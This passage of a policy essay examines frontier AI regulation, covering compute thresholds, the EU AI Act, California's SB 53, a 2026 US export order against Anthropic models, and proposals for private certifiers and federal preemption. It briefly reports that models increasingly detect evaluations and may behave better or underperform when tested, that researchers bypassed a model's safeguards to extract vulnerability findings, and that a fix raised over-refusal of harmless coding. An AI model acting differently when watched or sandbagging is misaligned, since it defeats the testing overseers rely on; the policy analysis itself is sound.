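Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. So the European threshold was just below the compute used for the leading model of 2023, and the American threshold was about five times that amount. Tests had not shown that models become dangerous at either level.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all use its threshold, which CSIS calls the reference point for most state bills. Copying has locked in a rule that was originally very easy to repeal, because three legislatures would now have to vote to remove the threshold.

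#### Too many models and too few

Since 2023, the thresholds have become worse at identifying the models their drafters had in mind. More models exceed the thresholds every year, and models below them are getting better.

The number of models above each compute threshold is hard to determine. CSIS, using Epoch's data for May 2026, counted three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more above 10^25. An Epoch list with entries up to about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26. Many developers don't publish their models' training compute, so Epoch often infers it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

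The CSIS count is almost certainly too low by now. It implies that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI, but Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators may not know the true number either, because no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

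Meanwhile, developers are learning to get more from each operation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the typical doubling time for this efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 2 × 10^25 by the end of 2026. A developer could then build a model as capable as those the executive order was meant to catch and stay well below the state thresholds.

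Legislators can't exempt models that are no longer remarkable and still cover dangerous, efficient ones just by changing the compute threshold. Raising it to 10^27 operations would exempt many unremarkable models, along with any efficient model that is dangerous. Lowering it would cover the efficient model but also many harmless ones.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models (those trained on a larger model's output) that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS thinks the tier was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. But another technique could produce small, powerful models without distillation, and legislators dropped the tier from the final text. A rule aimed at one method would have risked lock-in, staying in law even after developers moved to other methods.

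#### Computation after training

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 20, and the user can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them will produce at least one correct answer 99 percent of the time. The model can also work through a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Both methods use computation that was not counted during training.

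*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the European Act nor the old executive order counts the computation a finished model uses to answer. SB 53 doesn't count it either. The paper suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the actual figure will vary greatly between tasks.

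*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and answering compute. This sum would track ability more closely than training compute alone, but it would make a worse legal threshold because users decide how long to run a model, so a developer couldn't calculate it in advance. The California Department of Technology, which reviews SB 53's definitions, has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on the first criterion, which helps explain why lawmakers keep using it.

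#### Who can change the numbers

The European Union's threshold is the easiest to update. The European Commission can change it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that needs no new legislation, although the European Parliament or the member states can block the act. Article 51 of the AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to update the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission can also designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

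So far this flexibility has achieved little. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also wanted a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision in April 2026, even though dozens of models were about to pass the existing threshold. A rule can apparently survive for political reasons even when it is easy to change. The French and German position also shows a risk of making rules easy to change, because the two governments wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies.

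California made its law harder to update, since only the legislature can act on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

Compute thresholds therefore support the worry about lock-in, but they are a fairly mild case because they only decide which companies have duties. When a threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary testing and paperwork, and when it is too high, some dangerous models go unregulated, as all models did before the law. An outdated pass mark on a bioweapons test could do more damage, because companies would keep releasing models with an official approval that no longer meant anything.

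### Does government know enough?

To set such a pass mark well, officials need to know which test predicts real harm. The American testing centre, CAISI, has useful experience but a budget of only $15 million. If Epoch's projection of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP is about right, that budget would cover half a million dollars of testing per model, with nothing left for retesting updated models or for the centre's other work.

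Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 frontier models in two years. It knows more than most regulators do about a new technology, but developers give it access voluntarily and it cannot require them to. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development but had not yet done so when they wrote.

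More money would not remove the limits of the tests themselves. Ruling out a dangerous ability was already difficult and is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or answer a question about pathogens less well than it could.

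Car regulators faced a version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. AI testers can make tests look more like real work or examine how a model behaves after release, but checking after release finds a problem only when the public is already exposed to it. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, an AI developer may not know that its model responds differently to tests.

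A fixed pass mark is risky because a regulator may choose a test that works on this year's models but fails on next year's. That risk is a weaker objection to government judgement in general. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That seems plausible, because an inspector doesn't need to know the ideal test for every future model to recognise that a company never tried a longer run or a better prompt. But judging individual cases also requires expertise, and a wrong judgement can do a lot of damage quickly.

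### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

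#### What officials knew

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

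The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's side from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. When it gave the same task to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

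Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government's assessment is much harder to check. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told members of Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when they asked who had done the analysis, he referred to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view of the safeguards is difficult to reconcile with an emergency order against the model.

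#### How they acted so fast

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Normally, a new regulation would require a published draft and public comment, and an export licence application would go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler confirmed that this letter had no interagency review and said none was necessary.

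The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Rozenshtein found it plausible, but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. A Harvard Law Review essay raised similar doubts. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law didn't clearly cover it. No court settled the question before the government lifted the order.

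#### What it cost and how it ended

By Anthropic's account, switching off both models worldwide meant recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Business customers had to find any software that called the models automatically and move it to something else.

The government first restored Mythos access to selected partners, and critics complained that it had chosen them unfairly and without explanation. By the time it lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, the kind of over-refusal that China's chatbot standard is meant to limit. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future models. But in the letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary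 Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

#### Too early or too late?

If Anthropic was right about the technique, the order was a damaging mistake that lasted 18 days. In the two-period example, it corresponds to a decision with a high chance of being wrong and a low chance of remaining in force. If Sacks was right, a normal rulemaking would have left a cyber weapon available to the public for months.

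Officials acted within days by skipping the steps that catch mistakes. They had no published standard for how serious a bypass must be before the government withdraws a model. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic may have exaggerated, but no developer had found a way to prevent every bypass.

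More testing before the launch would not necessarily have helped. The US government, Britain's institute and private firms had helped attack Fable's safeguards before release, for thousands of hours in total, but the two sides lacked a shared way to judge the result. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A government version of that list, written before June, might have settled the matter over a weekend. Government was late on this point, and officials could have written the missing rule without knowing the ideal bioweapons test.

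### Making a rule easier to change

Governments have several ways to act now and still correct a mistake later. Each reduces lock-in by giving someone the power to change the rule or let it lapse, but that power can also do harm.

#### Agency rulemaking

Legislators can set the goal and let an agency choose the threshold and test. The agency can then revise them without a new statute and can employ people who understand the technology. In the United States, though, it must normally publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the final version in court. The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. At that pace, a rule begun in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first framework, would be ready in autumn 2027.

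A statute could let the agency tighten a rule immediately for six months while it goes through the full procedure. The agency could use this power to respond to a newly discovered bypass or a test that models have learned to recognise. It could also misuse the power by renewing one "temporary" rule after another, so the statute would need to limit renewals. The power would give large companies another reason to court the agency's staff, because a small technical amendment could be worth billions to them.

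#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause reverses the usual advantage of an existing rule, since the rule's supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. In the example, a wrong rule with such a clause had only a 0.2 chance of surviving, which may be too low. When 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Officials who use a power tend to defend it, and legislators don't want the blame if something goes wrong after it lapses.

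Good rules can also expire by accident. In July 2023 the federal programme that set anti-terrorism standards for high-risk chemical plants lapsed, and the government could no longer enforce its standards. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate.

In the two-period example, even a small risk that a right rule lapses by accident cancels the benefit of the sunset. If being without the rule in period two means a loss of 6, the same as waiting, a 6 percent chance of a lapse is enough to make the sunset rule worse than the mandated process. Legislators can reduce the risk by keeping the old rule in force until they vote on a replacement, but this brings back some of the lock-in.

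An expiry date could also change how companies respond to a rule. A developer that expects a strict security rule to lapse in two years may rent a temporary solution when it should build a permanent one, and may spend the second year lobbying.

#### Scheduled reviews and automatic updates

A scheduled review takes less work and is safer than a sunset clause because a good rule stays in force if nobody acts, though a bad rule does too. California's yearly recommendations will give legislators evidence and an occasion to use it, but legislators can ignore both. The European Commission had more authority than California's Department of Technology and still left the European threshold unchanged, which suggests that California's legislators might also do nothing.

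A stronger version would put the agency's recommendation into effect unless the legislature rejected it within, say, 90 days. This would let officials change the law on a technical subject that few elected members have time to study.

A formula could also update the threshold automatically, though the AI Act doesn't have one. A legislature could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, which makes sense if the aim is to monitor the frontier, but much less sense if the aim is to guard against dangerous models. A model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when far larger models exist and the formula has exempted it. Developers could also keep their largest runs secret, and regulators would struggle to find out.

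#### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and narrowing them as knowledge improves. Developers would first be legally required to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment. Regulators and third parties would closely watch how they did so, while government urgently built up expertise. Over time, more requirements would become specific rules. Some could be specific from the beginning, since the right level of detail varies by requirement.

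In the bioweapon example, the law might at first only prohibit releases that give novices serious help with a weapon. A company reports that 12 percent of novices finished the harmless stand-in task and that its filters sometimes leak. The regulator decides that this is too much help and publishes its reasons. A second company reports 4 percent with better filters, and the regulator allows the release. After several such cases, other developers can see roughly where the limit is, and the regulator can write it down as a number. If the stand-in task is a poor test, the regulator can stop relying on it in the next case without waiting for the law to be amended.

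This approach deals with lock-in better than the others because it contains little detail that could become outdated. However, it costs more to enforce and leaves companies less certain about what they must do. Fixed rules are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking, where a company passes the required test and ignores a danger the test doesn't measure.

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven explicit assumptions. Two are that safety practices are still at an early stage and that developers are best placed to improve them. Another is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, which is why the principles have to be binding. The record of the last three years supports all of these fairly well.

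The assumption about regulators is shakier. Principles are attractive partly because officials don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, but someone still has to decide whether each company has met them. A small agency facing a large developer's lawyers and scientists may approve whatever the company presents. Ritchie and colleagues also propose a flexible, principles-based British regulator for the most advanced AI, but Markus Anderljung helped write both works, so their support is not fully independent.

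Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. The largest have the money to do so. Anthropic survived the export order and went public five months later. A smaller frontier developer might not survive losing its main product for 18 days, and it could avoid safe releases because it fears unpredictable officials.

The greater problem with broad principles is the discretion they give officials. Officials can use a word like "safe" to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and outsiders will find it hard to tell. The export order raised this suspicion. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. Without published criteria, the government had no good way to prove that the order wasn't retaliation, though these facts don't show that it was.

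At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A law based on principles could avoid this by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, with any dangerous technical details removed, and to treat similar models alike. Companies would also need a quick appeal to a court or an expert panel, because a ruling six months after the order may come too late to save the product. These safeguards would slow officials down by days or weeks, so the law would have to let an emergency order take effect immediately and expire soon afterwards unless the regulator justified it.

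## Ways of combining the three models

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and writing specific rules later, which moves a regime gradually toward government-set content. Many supporters of pledges and required plans expect a similar shift on a larger scale, from pledges to required plans and then to government rules, roughly as Karnofsky proposed. Legislators can also run the models side by side, or give part of the work to private bodies they supervise.

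### Pledges first, rules later

Aviation is the most favorable precedent for the sequence. In the early 1920s, American aircraft needed no federal certificate, and insurers relied on Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing body, to inspect them. Industry leaders then asked for regulation because they thought aviation couldn't grow until the public trusted it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft.

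A later aviation case looks more like an AI safety framework. From about 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to set up safety management systems, in which an airline looks for its own hazards and checks whether its remedies work. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, Congress told the FAA to make these systems compulsory. The FAA issued the rule for airlines in 2015 and extended it to charter operators and some manufacturers in 2024.

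But the airlines' plans came on top of detailed government rules about engines, crews and maintenance. An airline with a poor plan still had to meet those rules, whereas a frontier developer with a poor framework has almost no such rules to meet. New stages of aviation regulation also tended to follow fatal accidents. The FAA dates from 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

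#### When the soft regime stays

One objection is that an early soft regime can delay or replace a stronger one, as happened with internet privacy in the United States. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission let websites regulate themselves. By 2000 it had found that only 20 percent of a random sample of sites even partly followed all four of its basic privacy practices, and it voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law. The next year a new chairman said it was too soon for one. Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law in 2024, even though self-regulation had produced the evidence its supporters promised.

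The European Union nearly did the same with AI. Late in the AI Act negotiations, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the largest models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first, but the European Parliament refused.

The newest American pledge could remain voluntary or become legally binding. In September 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, made while the administration considered giving it legal force. The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has until 31 December to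 form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on time and keep its promise without ever completing an audit.

#### What should trigger the next stage

European carmakers offer a better example of moving from voluntary pledges to binding rules. In 1998, under an open threat of legislation, their trade association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The 2008 average was about 154 grams. Because the pledge had a number and a date, the industry had clearly missed it, and the EU passed a binding limit in 2009, although the voluntary stage had taken a decade.

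A year after the Seoul pledge's deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework. That is enough reason to require plans by law, since companies would only have to do what they have already promised.

Governments need more evidence to set the content of a commitment than to require a plan, but they can set some parts before others. Incident reporting is ready for government-set content now. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of event that California's SB 53 doesn't cover, and writing a better definition of an incident requires no new science. A pass mark for bioweapons risk is much less ready, because nobody has shown that a particular test predicts real help to an attacker. It would become ready if quicker tests gave the same results as careful studies, or if most companies had used the same threshold for a couple of years without trouble.

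Someone also has to decide when practices are ready to become requirements. Karnofsky allowed about two years for trying them out. That time has passed, and no official was responsible for checking whether they were ready. A statute could assign that job, for example by requiring an agency either to propose a bioweapons test by a fixed date or to explain publicly why it still can't.

### The European arrangement

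The European Union has gone furthest in combining the models. Its AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Each company writes a framework under the Code, and a public regulator can overrule the company.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform businesses that build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. It adds safety duties for models with systemic risk, but doesn't specify how much risk reduction is enough.

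That was left to the Code. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the developers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A company that follows the safety chapter decides which of its own risk tiers are unacceptable. Around the time of release, it sends the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report justifying its decision. It must use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched and found nobody qualified.

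The Code is more specific about incidents. The company has five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Neither deadline depends on anyone being hurt, so the Code seems to cover the kind of break-in that SB 53 did not cover.

#### Signing and not signing

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must prove compliance another way.

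Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline, but it now has a stronger reason to write a framework, at least for any model above the Act's threshold. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. TechInformed noted that the list had no Chinese companies. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign, much as Conner later accused Washington of running a licensing system that it called voluntary.

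The EU can move from the Code toward government-set content without amending the Act, which is an advantage over California. Under the Act, companies can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission can also give the Code general validity across the Union, or write common rules if it finds the Code inadequate.

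#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the new powers. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

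On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests but didn't name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

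The Commission then sharpened its language. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly when discussing particular incidents. By early December the Commission had sent letters and issued warnings but had announced no fine or recall.

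The regulator may also be learning about incidents too slowly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU heard about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. That is still more than SB 53 required.

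In the bioweapon example, the competitor with the 50 percent threshold could put that figure in its framework and sign the Code. The AI Office could then test the model, conclude that the company hadn't adequately reduced the risk, and order better safeguards. California's Attorney General has no such power under SB 53. The European scheme is therefore close to Braithwaite's, except that a company doesn't need approval before it releases a model. It will be unclear how strict the scheme is until the Office rejects a framework that a large company wants to keep.

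### The bills in Congress

In the second half of 2026, American legislators moved from required plans toward a similar mixture. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began on 23 July as a mandated-process bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the original cosponsors.

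The Hugging Face attack soon made the FRONTIER Act look inadequate. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on keeping models contained and to have a committee session on the bill in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September.

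Trahan's November revision lets officials order specific corrections to a company's safety measures. In the bioweapon example, if the red team got past the filters, officials could tell the company to repair them, regardless of its framework. The revised bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. But it contains no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The company writes the framework, and officials change it case by case. As with broad principles, developers will struggle to predict what they must correct until officials have decided several cases.

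The SAFE AI Act would let government set more of the content. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the draft, models would also have to meet federal safety standards, and government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before any use, even internal use. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

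Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes straight to a licence.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators | Independent verification organisations |
| What government decides | Corrections to a company's measures | Safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Whether to approve each release |
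| Power over a dangerous model | Can block it | Can block it, with emergency orders | Can refuse approval |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined | Two Democrats and a Republican | Schiff, a Democrat |

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the bill's biggest problem. This sequence is defensible because officials need time to write standards and a dangerous model may appear before they finish. But during that time the government could halt a model without the standards that would normally define "dangerous" for companies. Commerce lacked such standards when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. The sponsors promise due process, and companies would depend on it heavily until the standards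 took effect. Publishing provisional criteria for emergency orders on the first day would help.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats take control that month, which makes a hearing and a vote more likely. They would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber, and he suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Maloy's support therefore matters more than one Republican vote normally would.

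### Private rule-writers under public supervision

Governments that lack expertise can also license private bodies to write the detailed rules. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides on the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it. Every AI company has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which writes the rules, inspects its clients and penalises violations. The government measures the clients' results and can withdraw a regulator's licence if they are poor.

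The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a more voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Joining would be optional, but a developer that kept its certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

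The White House is considering a related idea. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA. It writes rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission generally has to approve, and can fine or expel brokers who break them.

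| | Who writes the detailed rules | Who enforces them | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Competing private regulators, to reach a public goal | The private regulator, under a public licence | No |
| Ball | Competing private standard-setters | The standard-setter, by withdrawing a certificate | Yes, but it loses the legal protection |
| A body like FINRA | One industry organisation, with public approval | The organisation, with a public agency behind it | Hardly ever |

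Private regulators can pay salaries that a public agency can't, and competing regulators could try several tests for bioweapons risk at once. But Hadfield and Clark's version depends on government being able to measure the outcome. Accidents in self-driving cars happen often enough to count, while AI catastrophes are too rare, so a careless regulator could go years without a catastrophe on its record.

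Ball's legal protection also has a drawback. A person injured by someone's misuse of a certified model could no longer sue its developer, even if the certificate gave little assurance of safety. Supporters reply that such lawsuits are slow, and that a firm with a clear standard to meet will probably do more for safety than a firm that has to guess what a jury might think.

#### The race to the easiest certifier

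If companies choose who certifies them, they have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 percent. For half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the plants cut their pollution.

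Illinois will use the older arrangement, in which AI developers choose and pay their auditors. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would face the same temptation to be lenient unless the final texts prevent developers from choosing them.

The threat of losing its licence deters a certifier less when it has few clients. Suppose a certifier has ten clients that pay the same fee, and one will leave unless it gets an undeserved pass. If the government catches the certifier giving that pass, the certifier loses its licence and all ten fees. Giving the pass is therefore profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. With two clients, it is profitable at any chance below 50 percent, because the certifier risks much less to keep the same fee. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so most certifiers would have few clients.

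Ball's proposal partly addresses this problem. If a certifier loses its licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But officials may hesitate to use a penalty that hits so many companies at once. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms, and in 2005 prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, partly because they feared losing another.

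Random assignment and central payment are simpler, and they don't require officials to put a certifier out of business. Government could also test certifiers by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability, hidden well enough to need a proper search, and seeing which of them find it. This would measure their competence without waiting for a disaster. It would also require a public testing centre skilled enough to build the model, so government would still have to pay for expertise under private regulation.

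A single industry body like FINRA prevents companies from shopping for the most lenient overseer because there is only one. However, it makes capture more likely, since the largest developers would probably dominate it. Like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, it would need the backing of a public regulator.

### Federal floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which preempts stronger state laws. This choice can matter more than the law's content, because a weak federal law would leave California's existing requirements in place if it set a floor but would displace them if it set a ceiling.

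| Federal law | As a floor | As a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a company to write and follow a plan | A state could add a 10 percent bioweapons threshold | The company's own threshold is the only one |
| Sets a 10 percent threshold | A state could require 5 percent | 10 percent applies everywhere |

Someone who wants government-set content should therefore be very reluctant to accept a ceiling in return for a federal law that only requires plans. The bargain looks better if the law sets real limits and a regulator can tighten them.

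The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If two states required incompatible tests, the developer would have to run both, and the strictest large state would in practice set national policy, even though voters elsewhere did not elect its legislature. This is a serious concern about detailed rules, but it is less convincing about the existing state laws, which are nearly identical.

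#### The three-year freeze

Obernolte and Trahan tried to strike this bargain in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft they released on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. The draft would have required large developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

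States would have kept their laws on AI use and deployment. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would enforce the federal version. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as a single baseline for development that largely preserves state authority over deployment.

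That line is hard to draw for the bioweapon promise. A state law requiring developers to run a particular test on a new model looks like regulation of development, while a law against selling residents a model that fails the test looks like regulation of deployment. A developer would have to do much the same work to comply with either. Courts could have spent much of the three years deciding whether such laws regulated development or deployment.

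Three years is also a long time when smaller models are improving quickly. A state that saw a new danger from them in the first year would have had to persuade Congress to act or wait for the three years to end. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.

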